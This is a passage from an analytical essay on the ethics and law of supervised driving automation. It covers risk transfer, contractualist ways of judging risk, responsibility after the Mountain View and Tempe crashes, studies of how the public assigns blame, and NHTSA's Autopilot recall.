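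In the stop-sign case, the person hit can truthfully complain that an attentive driver would have stopped, even if every pedestrian's risk of dying in traffic, including their own, has fallen by 90%. The complaint is strong if the maker could have made the car stop, as it surely could at a stop sign. It is much weaker if the error is an unavoidable by-product of the software that prevents the other deaths. Most of the complaint's force therefore comes from the harm being avoidable, which already counted against premise 3 when the alternative was better driver monitoring.

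The complaint may also reflect a concern for pedestrians who cross carefully. Pedestrians rely on drivers to obey signs and lights, and can protect themselves from many ordinary dangers by crossing only where traffic has to stop. Suppose human drivers kill 900 pedestrians who step out carelessly and 100 who cross with care, and that with the system the numbers are 300 and 150. Total deaths fall by 55%, but deaths among careful pedestrians rise by half. This could happen if machines make errors that no pedestrian could expect. It would be a risk transfer even though no crash statistics count careful pedestrians separately.

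### The case for accepting any net gain

Refusing the vehicle in Goodall's example would save 100 pedestrians but leave 1,000 car occupants to die, so refusal doesn't look cautious. The occupants have families too, and most of them did nothing wrong. Anyone who wants to refuse the vehicle has to explain why preventing 100 pedestrian deaths matters more than preventing 1,000 occupant deaths.

The fact that we can picture the pedestrians is a bad explanation, because when a regulator decides whether to allow the vehicle, nobody knows which pedestrians or which occupants will die. Only after the vehicles go on sale can reporters name the people they kill, and nobody can ever name the people they save. Some philosophers defend giving some priority to people we can identify, as in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, which distinguishes people we know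 to exist from positions that perhaps nobody will occupy. That priority favors neither group at the time of the regulator's decision.

Waiting for a safer system can lead to many more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes *The Enemy of Good*, in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, automated cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators kept them off the market until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and they saved 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future they examined, and in the near term in most of them.

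The model compares release dates but doesn't account for who dies. But a rule against risk transfer can also delay release. If fixing the danger to pedestrians took two years, waiting would prevent 200 pedestrian deaths but allow 2,000 occupant deaths that the system would have prevented.

The model describes highly automated cars that improve as they cover more miles. It fits supervised systems less well because their drivers may pay less attention as the machine improves. Kalra also told RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right time for release is probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. So even someone who cares only about total harm has a reason to worry about school buses, because angry parents might get the system banned.

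The best argument for accepting the vehicle is that "pedestrians" and "occupants" are mostly the same people at different times. Suppose that 300 million people all ride the same amount and walk the same amount. If there are 1,000 fewer deaths in cars and 100 more on foot each year, each person's annual risk of dying on the road falls by three in a million. The European rule would forbid this system even though it makes everyone safer. That seems to be a mistake, and the rule should be based on each person's total risk instead of the risk in each category of road use.

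Goodall's own figures for buses show that counting deaths by category can mislead. Per mile driven, American buses killed twice as many people outside the vehicle as cars did (1.6 against 0.8 per 100 million miles). Nobody concludes from this that people should drive instead. If a bus carries more than twice as many people as a car, it kills fewer people outside the vehicle per passenger-mile, and its own passengers are far safer.

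But some people never travel by car. Suppose they make up 30 million of the 300 million and do 30% of the walking. They suffer 30 of the 100 extra pedestrian deaths and get none of the benefit, so their yearly risk rises by one in a million. For the other 270 million, it falls by about 3.4 in a million. The people who never travel by car are worse off overall, and many of them are probably poor, old or disabled.

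In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman says that a system should be acceptable on risk transfer, negligent driving and several other counts before its maker optimizes whatever else it likes. Read strictly, so that no risk transfer is acceptable, this rule would exclude a system that saved 1,000 occupants but killed one more pedestrian. Such a strict rule is very hard to defend. A limit on how much worse off any group may be would be easier to defend, but someone would have to choose the limit.

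### Judging the risk before or after the outcome

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the strongest individual complaint on each side, without adding up small complaints from many people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) describes two ways to assess complaints about a risky activity. We can assess them before the outcome (*ex ante*), so that a one-in-a-million chance of injury counts as a very small burden. Or we can assess them by the outcome (*ex post*), so that an injury that someone will almost certainly suffer counts in full, even though we don't yet know who that will be.

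In the usual example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. If we judge flying by the risk beforehand, that risk is a smaller burden than giving up flying, so flights may go ahead. If we judge it by the outcome afterwards, about ten people have severe injuries, which are worse than anyone's missed holiday, so flying seems wrong. Most people find judging by the outcome far too strict, which is the main reason for preferring to judge beforehand.

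On the roads, the conclusions of the two approaches can switch, because people die whichever option we choose. Suppose that 40,000 of 340 million people die on the roads each year, and that everyone faces the same risk, about 12 in 100,000. A new system cuts yearly deaths to 20,000, but all the victims are among 20 million children who take school buses. Each child's risk rises to 100 in 100,000, and everyone else's falls to zero.

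Judged beforehand, each child loses 88 in 100,000 and nobody else gains more than 12, so the children can reasonably reject the system. Judged afterwards, someone dies with or without the system, so it is allowed if the number of deaths can break the tie. This reverses the result for flying, where judging afterwards was too strict and judging beforehand was lenient.

Judging by people's risks beforehand seems right about the school buses. It also gives a sensible answer in Goodall's case, where the risk to people who never ride rises by one in a million, while the others would miss a reduction of 3.4 in a million if regulators refused the vehicle. On this approach, a system is unacceptable if some group's total risk rises by more than anyone else's falls. Someone who adds up deaths would accept both systems, so much of the disagreement is about whether many small gains can outweigh a large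 loss to each of a few people.

But a serious weakness of this approach is that its answer can depend on what we happen to know. If the maker learned the names of the 100 pedestrians, each of them would face near-certain death and could reject the vehicle, even though it would kill as many people as before. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that judging beforehand gives implausible priority to preventing harm to identified people, but he also rejects judging afterwards. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. That would at least recognize that a child who faces a one-in-1,000 risk every year has a complaint even if the bus always arrives safely.

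### If everyone's total risk falls

Even if no group's total risk rises, however finely we divide people, one kind of risk may still rise. Koopman and Widen describe a computer driver that keeps crashing at emergency scenes, a case based on a federal investigation of Tesla. A firefighter's yearly risk of dying on the road might be 130 in a million, including 10 from working at such scenes. If widespread use of the system doubled the risk at the scenes to 20 but cut the rest from 120 to 90, the firefighter's total risk would fall to 110.

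The firefighter didn't choose the system but has gained from it, so can't complain of being worse off. It may still be unfair that office workers gain more. Berkey would want the maker to spread the benefits more equally, but not if that meant more deaths, because Berkey generally puts reducing total harm before equality. Withdrawing the system wouldn't help the firefighter.

The firefighter can still object to avoidable crashes. If the maker could design the car to recognize a parked fire engine, the firefighter can demand it, and a lower total does not justify refusing. Endörfer cites a similar principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. So premise 3 is close to the truth when everyone's total risk falls and the maker has already taken every reasonable precaution. If the maker hasn't, the car's behavior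 at emergency scenes can be unsafe even though the firefighter is better off with the system than without it.

An injured person also still has a claim to compensation, even if the maker did nothing wrong. In the air travel case, Endörfer imagines that a farmer called Jeb loses an arm to falling debris and that $500,000 would make up for it. Paying each of the ten million people at risk 50 cents in advance would cost the same as paying $500,000 to each of the ten who end up injured. But telling Jeb afterwards that he had already had his 50 cents would be callous. A driving system that lowers everyone's risk in advance similarly gives each person a small benefit, and its maker can't use that benefit as a reason to owe nothing to the person the car hits.

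No payment makes up for a death, but compensation can support the victim's family without being ruinously expensive. If ten million cars had the system and it killed 100 people a year whom human drivers alone would not have killed, paying each family $5 million would cost $50 per car a year.

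## Who is responsible when the supervisor fails

A maker can owe money to an injured person without having done anything wrong, so deciding who pays for a crash doesn't decide who was to blame for it. "Responsible" has at least four meanings that matter here. In an invented example, a car with a supervised driving system waits at a red light, sets off before the light changes and hits a cyclist while the driver is reading a message.

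- *Causing the crash.* The machine caused it by setting off, and the driver by not braking. If either had acted differently, the cyclist would be unhurt.
- *Having the duty to prevent it.* The driver had a duty to watch the light. The maker had a duty to sell a car that doesn't do this, or at least one whose driver can reliably stop it.
- *Being blameworthy.* A person deserves blame for failing in a duty without a good excuse. Reading a message is no excuse, but a sudden stroke would be.
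- *Being liable.* The law or an insurance contract can make someone pay for the damage whether or not they deserve blame.

The system's average safety doesn't settle any of these questions. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, an ethical analysis of fully autonomous cars, starts by assuming that such cars will crash less than the average driver, but that assumption leaves open who is responsible for a crash. Even if the system in the example halves crashes overall, the machine still set off at a red light, the driver looked away, and the cyclist has a hospital bill.

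### Whether lives saved excuse a death

Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver that halves deaths should still be held responsible for negligent driving. They note that saving 1,000 lives doesn't entitle a person to kill someone, and that 40 years of perfect driving don't excuse a crash caused by running a red light while drunk. A good record may reduce the penalty, but guilt depends on the facts of the particular case.

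This reasoning applies less clearly to the people who design the system. Driving drunk one evening did nothing to make the driver's 40 good years possible. But a designer's single decision to release a version of the software may lead to both the lives saved and the deaths. A vaccine developer is in the same position, and nobody accuses the developer of homicide over a rare fatal reaction that no one could have prevented.

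As with risk transfer, the test is whether the harm was avoidable or the good results depended on it. Suppose a system cuts deaths from 100 a year to 50, and ten of the remaining deaths happen when cars start moving at a red light. If engineers could have fixed this with a month's work and made nothing else worse, the flaw did not help save the other 50 people, so their survival doesn't excuse it any more than the drunk driver's 40 years excuse driving drunk. But if every known fix would have made cars hesitate at green lights and caused 20 deaths in other crashes, releasing the software as it was seems reasonable. The same test works for drivers. An ambulance driver who carefully passes a red light can cite the patient's life as a reason, because saving the patient depended on passing it.

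Total lives saved can be evidence that a design decision was reasonable, but they don't excuse an unreasonable one. Koopman and Widen are stricter about deliberate violations of traffic law. They say no maker should release cars that ignore traffic signals just because the designers think doing so is safe, and that a maker who finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

They also propose holding the manufacturer responsible whenever a computer driver falls short of the standard for human drivers, without requiring proof that an engineer was at fault. In their example, the manufacturer invites the occupant to nap, and the car then runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. In a supervised car, the occupant has agreed to stay awake and watch, and Tesla has argued that this makes the driver the responsible party.

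### The Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Autopilot appears to have steered the car into it. *Unsafe At Any Level* quotes Tesla's response that Huang knew Autopilot wasn't perfect and that the crash could have happened only if he wasn't paying attention, despite multiple warnings from the car. "The fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise," the company wrote, and it said it hadn't broken any.

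Tesla's argument seems to be this:

1. The driver knew that the system made errors and needed watching.
2. The driver freely agreed to watch, and could have done so.
3. The driver didn't watch, and the crash followed.
4. Someone who breaks such an agreement is responsible for what follows.

Therefore the driver, and nobody else, is responsible.

This fits the way we usually think about machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that an operating manual gives users control over a machine by telling them what it will do, and that users accept responsibility for the results when they use it. If someone burns a house down with an ordinary candle, we hold the user responsible. If the candle explodes, we hold the maker responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

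A car that steers into a barrier seems more like the exploding candle. Tesla could answer that it warned drivers Autopilot might do such things, but a candle maker can't escape responsibility by printing "may explode" on the box. Smith similarly objects that Tesla's reasoning would also excuse a company that sold an outrageously dangerous car with a warning that said so.

Smith adds that the same reasoning would seem to apply if the driver had hit a pedestrian, and this shows that Tesla's premise about promises is false. Neither Tesla nor the driver has promised the pedestrian anything, yet both have a duty not to injure people in the street. People can be liable for injuring strangers on the road without having broken any promise to them.

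Huang had accepted Tesla's terms, so the argument is stronger in his case than in a pedestrian's. Even then, it shows only that the driver was responsible. To conclude "and nobody else", Tesla must also assume that holding one party responsible relieves the other, and it gave no reason to believe this. A lifeguard who sleeps while a swimmer drowns has still failed, even if the swimmer recklessly ignored the warning flags.

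Huang had earlier complained about how the car behaved at that off-ramp, so he had a special reason to watch the road there. If the complaint reached Tesla, the company also knew about a specific danger.

### Whether anyone could keep the agreement

According to Premise 2, the driver could have watched. People generally don't deserve blame for failing to do what they couldn't do. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to travel between them. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we don't hold the technician responsible. A driver who has half a second to stop a car that sets off at a red light is in a similar position, even if they were watching closely.

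Most lapses are less clear-cut. A driver can watch the road at almost any given moment, but doing so for hundreds of hours without a lapse is much harder. Suppose a careful driver encounters 50 dangerous machine errors over several years and has a 98% chance of correcting each one. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Although the driver could have caught any one of these errors, it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to catch all 50.

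The lapses are even more predictable for the maker. If a company's cars make 10,000 dangerous errors a year and drivers miss 2% of them, the company can expect about 200 crashes, though it can't know who will have them. *Unsafe At Any Level* describes a legal test that fits this situation. A designer could be liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists knew of a systematic relationship between such accidents and a precaution the designer hadn't taken. The article argues that nearly 70 years of research had established such a relationship for cars that rely on people to monitor them.

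It also compares the driver to someone on a two-person team where only the teammate has the instructions. The teammate may stop at any point without notice, leaving the other person to finish the job and take all the blame if it fails. The comparison captures how hard it is to take over from a partner whose weaknesses you don't know, though it is a little unfair to carmakers, since a driver can see the road and usually knows where the car should go.

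The research is not an excuse for every lapse. Although it is unreasonable to ask drivers for hours of unbroken attention, it is reasonable to ask them not to watch a film. A driver whose mind wandered has a much better excuse than one who hung a weight on the steering wheel to make it seem that their hands were on it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a human operator who has a duty to prevent accidents but little control over the machine can take the blame when it fails, while the technology appears faultless. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

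One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots raised the nose when it needed to be lowered. American news reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace. The design of the controls also kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing.

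Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 hadn't malfunctioned, which left only the pilots to blame.

The definition of Level 2 can have the same effect. As Smith puts it, a Level 2 system is only promised to work until it doesn't. The driver has to handle whatever the system doesn't, so under this definition a system that steers at a barrier has not failed to do its job.

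Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see that anything had gone wrong, and that investigators had been looking into the cause for months before the story became public. A supervising driver is more exposed to blame, because the danger is usually visible through the windscreen and reporters may describe the crash the same day.

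We can't determine from the idea of a moral crumple zone alone when blame is misplaced. Some drivers deserve most of the blame they get. To decide whether a particular driver does, we need to know what that driver could have done and who else could have prevented the crash.

### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

Elish worries about blame falling on the wrong person, whereas Matthias feared that there might be nobody to blame. To be responsible, people need to know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict its behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a company loses a lot of money as a result. No one had enough control over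 the lift to take responsibility for the delay. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*.

FSD's neural network may similarly set off at a red light for reasons that no engineer can explain. But the gap in responsibility is smaller than it looks, because Tesla trains the network before installing it in customers' cars and can measure how often each version makes a given kind of error. It can therefore know that its cars will run some red lights without knowing which ones. Matthias also allows that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if it hadn't properly warned buyers of the dangers. The maker of a supervised driving system has also chosen to rely on the driver to catch the errors.

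*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to prevent responsibility gaps through design. It takes the idea of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons and sets two conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate it. George and colleagues use a version in which that person must also be aware of being responsible.

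Having a human present isn't enough to meet these conditions. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has no real control over it. People may also be able to intervene without understanding what the machine can do. When a car sets off on red, tracking has failed, because the driver, the engineers and everyone at the junction had good reason to want it to wait. The driver can make up for this failure only if they have time to stop the car.

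Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also note that different kinds of responsibility require different amounts of control. Some kinds of liability to pay require only that a person caused the harm in a fairly simple sense, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a driver had half a second to react, it could therefore be fair for the insurer to pay for the damage but unfair for a court to convict the driver.

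Drivers may not notice when they lose the kind of control that matters. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues searched interviews with 99 Tesla owners who had an early version of FSD. They looked for remarks about feeling safe or unsafe and checked whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It hadn't in any of the 37 remarks about feeling unsafe, but it also hadn't in 13 of the 54 about feeling safe. In one of those 13, the owner kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking, and so had kept control. In another, the owner had come to trust lane changes that made no sense at the time, because they so often turned out to be right. The remarks came from a keyword search, so the numbers don't show how common either attitude is.

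Automation may also weaken drivers' sense of responsibility. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt less in control of an action as automation increased. People who don't feel that they caused something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. A driver can therefore keep the whole legal duty while feeling less and less responsible for what the car does.

### The death in Tempe

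Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The operator was an employee rather than a customer, and the car was a prototype, but the operator had much the same job as the driver of a supervised car.

Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down until just before the impact. Elish notes that the operator may have been checking the screen used to monitor the system, which would have been part of the job. But police later said the operator had been streaming a television show.

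Uber's software had failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a report that the Volvo would have been expected to stop in time if that braking had been on. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Uber had also disabled emergency braking in its own system to reduce potential clashes with human intervention. That reason had some merit, because a car that brakes hard without cause is also dangerous. But it meant that if the software made a mistake, Herzberg's life depended on the attention of the person supervising it.

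Soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Awad, Levine and colleagues note in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) that a county prosecutor cleared the company of criminal charges. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB criticized the operator's inattention, Uber's safety practices, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk at night.

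The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone. The operator's whole job was to watch the road, and the difficulty of staying alert doesn't excuse streaming a show. But only the operator was criminally punished for a death that Uber could probably have prevented by leaving the car's automatic emergency braking on. The prosecutor may still have been right not to charge Uber, since criminal guilt requires more than contributing to a death.

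There was also no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the software's mistake, but people at Uber decided to switch off the braking and rely on the operator. Those decisions were hard to trace to individuals. A crash is much easier to trace to the one person on video at the wheel than to a meeting where several people approved a setting. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to a system that it becomes hard to see what any of them is responsible for.

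### Whom people blame

Awad and colleagues tested whether the public reaction to such crashes was part of a general pattern. They asked Americans to read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first, and each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame for these crashes on the second driver, whether it was a human or a machine.

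In the other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, so both had made a mistake. Participants rated each of them on a scale from 0 to 100, and in all five studies they blamed humans more than machines:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
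| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The direction of the gap is consistent across the studies, but its size varies a lot. It was less than three points in the fifth study, which was the largest and the only one with a nationally representative sample. These results are weak evidence that the public reliably excuses machines.

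In the second study, a fully automated car or its maker got 75.6 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian, but only 59.5 if a human was supposed to be supervising, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases. A company might therefore attract less blame just by putting a human behind the wheel, even if that person could do little to prevent a crash.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people hold a driver less responsible when the driver could do little to prevent a crash. Each of 250 participants read one of five versions of a story in which a car had driven itself well for a long time, then suddenly asked its driver, Robyn, to take over. Robyn failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the version, Robyn had been paying full attention, or had been using the entertainment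 system or daydreaming for a short or long time. Participants rated how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were.

Participants recognized that a distracted Robyn was less able to prevent the crash, but those who thought Robyn less able to take control didn't detectably blame Robyn less or the manufacturer more. Robyn's blame ratings were more than 50 points higher than those of either the car or the manufacturer. Participants blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for deliberately doing something else. Many of their reasons resembled Tesla's: the driver had chosen to use such a car, and the manual explained what it required.

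The gap is much larger than in Awad and colleagues' studies, perhaps because Robyn's car signalled for help. People might judge a driver less harshly if the car set off on red without warning. Beckers and colleagues also didn't tell their 250 participants how hard it is to monitor a machine, and 201 of them may not have known, because they had rarely or never driven a partly automated car.

These results don't show who deserves the blame, since the public could be wrong, but jurors come from that same public. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with makers in crashes where both human and machine erred, leaving makers with too little pressure to improve their designs. They note that before the 1960s, people blamed car crashes on drivers, and carmakers had little reason to build cars that protected their occupants. They also fear that drivers might learn not to correct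 a machine's mistake if doing nothing shifts the blame to the machine.

### Why blame need not add up to 100%

Both research teams let participants rate each party separately, so the scores didn't have to add up to 100. In Awad and colleagues' first study, the machine averaged 57 points when a human was supervising it, and the human averaged more. These ratings make sense because blaming one party more doesn't require blaming the other less.

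The formula for the pair's crash rate helps explain why. Reducing either the machine's rate of dangerous errors or the driver's miss rate to zero would prevent every crash caused by an uncorrected error. If a car sets off on red and crashes while its driver is reading a message, either the maker or the driver could have prevented the whole crash, so it would be odd to say that each was responsible for half of it.

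Compensation is different, because a cyclist with $50,000 in losses should receive $50,000 however many people were at fault, and someone has to divide that bill among them. Koopman and Widen want victims to be able to bring ordinary negligence claims for routine crashes, which they think would be quicker and cheaper than relying on product liability alone.

There is a case for making the maker and the driver together pay more for a crash than the victim receives. Suppose better driver monitoring costs $60 per car and prevents 0.002 crashes over the car's life. At $50,000 per crash, it saves $100. A maker that pays half the cost of each crash would save only $50, so it has no financial reason to install the monitoring. Paying the full cost would give it one. The driver may also need to face the full cost to have enough reason to put the phone away. The victim could still receive $50,000,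 with the rest going to the state as fines.

The person blamed for a crash may also not be the one best able to prevent the next. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake unexpectedly. The driver behind takes the blame every time, but blaming these drivers does little to prevent more crashes. The robotaxi company could prevent many of them by changing how its cars brake.

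Sharing responsibility between driver and maker reduces each party's blame only if the total blame is fixed. The common worry that sharing excuses everyone, because the driver can blame the machine and the maker can cite the driver's agreement, depends on that assumption. If the total isn't fixed, neither Uber's decision to disable the brakes nor the operator's decision to stream a show excuses the other party.

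The problem of many hands remains. An accident report that lists ten contributing factors may leave nobody answerable for anything specific. Assigning duties before any crash would help. Drivers could have a duty to watch the road, put their phones away and intervene when they have time. Makers could have a duty to keep dangerous errors rare and correctable, check that drivers are watching, and describe the system honestly. Within the company, a named person could sign off on each release, including its estimated miss rate. Investigators could then check separately whether each duty was met.

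If investigators find that nobody could have reacted in the time available, the driver deserves less blame, but the maker may deserve more for relying on a safeguard that couldn't work. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that responsibility should shift towards the maker when automation reduces a driver's ability to intervene. If the maker couldn't have foreseen the problem, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxes.

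Harsher punishment would probably do little to keep drivers alert on long, uneventful trips. A driver in Huang's position already risks death, and a fine is unlikely to add much deterrence. Penalties make more sense for deliberate choices such as using a phone, especially when the likely victim is a pedestrian. A manufacturer's choices about cameras, warnings and brakes are nearly all deliberate, and its engineers have months to weigh them, so liability for crashes is more likely to change its behavior.

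## How regulators and courts decide

An agency that orders recalls, a jury that awards damages, or an authority that decides whether the system may go on sale can judge a maker's choices about cameras, warnings and brakes. Each applies its own test, and none has to decide whether driver and machine together crash less than the driver alone. A system could fail any of these tests even if premise 2 is true.

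| Test | What it mainly judges | How a system could fail although the pair is safer than the driver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk (US recalls) | One defect at a time, in the machine's behaviour or in how the maker keeps drivers attentive | One defect is dangerous enough by itself |
| Reasonable alternative design (lawsuits in many US states) | The maker's choice of design | A safer design was available at reasonable cost |
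| Consumer expectations (lawsuits in some US states, including Florida) | The product, against what an ordinary buyer expects of it | It is less safe than buyers expect |
| As low as reasonably practicable (British workplace law) | The precautions of whoever creates the risk | A further precaution would not cost grossly more than it is worth |
| UN Regulation 171 (approval in Europe) | The machine's behaviour, driver monitoring and the maker's procedures | It misses one requirement |
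| Article 39 (EU exemptions) | The new technology, against the safety that existing rules secure | Cars that follow the existing rules are safer still |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | The machine without a supervisor | It needs a supervisor, so it can't count as self-driving |

Only Article 39 gives the pair's crash rate an obvious place in the decision, and even there the comparison isn't with the driver alone.

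### Unreasonable risk

American carmakers don't need permission to sell a supervised driving system. They certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, none of which covers supervised driving, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it suspects a defect. The 1966 federal vehicle safety law defines safety as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents that result from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. If a defect creates such a risk, the carmaker must tell the owners and fix it.

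Congress attached this duty to defects, and a defect can be in a single component or one aspect of the car's performance. The maker of the safest car on the market still has to repair it if the heated seats can catch fire. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because it had programmed a test version of FSD to roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by this, so the recall could not have been based on the cars' crash record. Koopman and Widen, who based their stop-sign case on this recall, say a system has to meet such fine-grained requirements in addition to reducing total harm.

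Judging each defect separately stops a maker from using good brakes to excuse bad steering. It can also lead to more crashes overall, but only when the defect has no remedy or the remedy makes owners use the system much less. A recall obliges the maker to remedy the defect, which Tesla can often do with a software update while owners go on using the system. Suppose a system prevents 500 crashes a year and causes 20 by setting off on red. Withdrawing it would mean 480 more crashes a year. If an update instead removes the 20 crashes and changes nothing else, the net number of crashes prevented rises from 480 a year to 500.

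The maker can also win under the "unreasonable" standard. In the law review article *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024) reports that Tesla owners filed 354 complaints of unexpected braking within nine months, and that NHTSA thought up to 416,000 cars might be affected. NHTSA later closed its evaluation, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

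A driver's mistake doesn't automatically clear the maker of responsibility. In 1975, a federal appeals court considered cracked wheels on General Motors pickup trucks, many of which had been overloaded with campers by their owners. The court held that a vehicle can be defective even if it fails partly because of ordinary abuse that the maker could have foreseen. There is a good case for treating over-trust the same way, since psychologists had described it decades before anyone sold a supervised driving system.

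### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's longest investigation of Autopilot shows how the agency reasons about a system whose driver is supposed to prevent the crash. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its investigators went through 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. That left 467:

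- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the steering by accident, and the car left the road.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though the driver had satisfied the car's monitoring.

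NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design had failed to keep drivers engaged. Tesla could have used the same figures to blame the drivers, since someone who has ten seconds to see a parked fire engine and doesn't brake has clearly failed. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' supervised systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak monitoring with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas drivers of the other cars NHTSA tested could adjust the steering by hand without switching the assistance off for good. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

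The crash analysis is weak evidence of whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous, because drivers who catch an error in time usually don't crash and so are mostly missing from it. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how often Autopilot users were inattentive, or whether they crashed more than they would have by hand, and NHTSA didn't claim that it did. The agency explained that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain, and that it had not relied on a simple comparison of crash counts with other makers' systems. It looked at whether crashes were avoidable and whether the design made them likely, which was enough for a finding of defect.

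Crashes after an accidental override are among those that the human adds when driver and machine work together, because the driver switched off the steering. Of the 55 that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. NHTSA still counted these crashes against Autopilot, because its design made it easy for drivers to think the car was still steering.

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. Tesla didn't agree with all of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's analysis, but it conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to Teslarati, Tesla responded under the recall by making visual alerts more prominent, adding checks on the driver and suspending drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

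It's unclear how well the remedy worked. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the main investigation and opened another into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the update. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which makes that part least likely to reach the drivers who most need it.

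### Poor visibility and red lights

NHTSA has since begun investigating FSD. Its investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, which Carrier Management (2025) describes as the first step before the agency can seek a recall. If the evaluation suggests a real problem, investigators move on to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, that analysis can end with no defect found, or with a recall or other required action.

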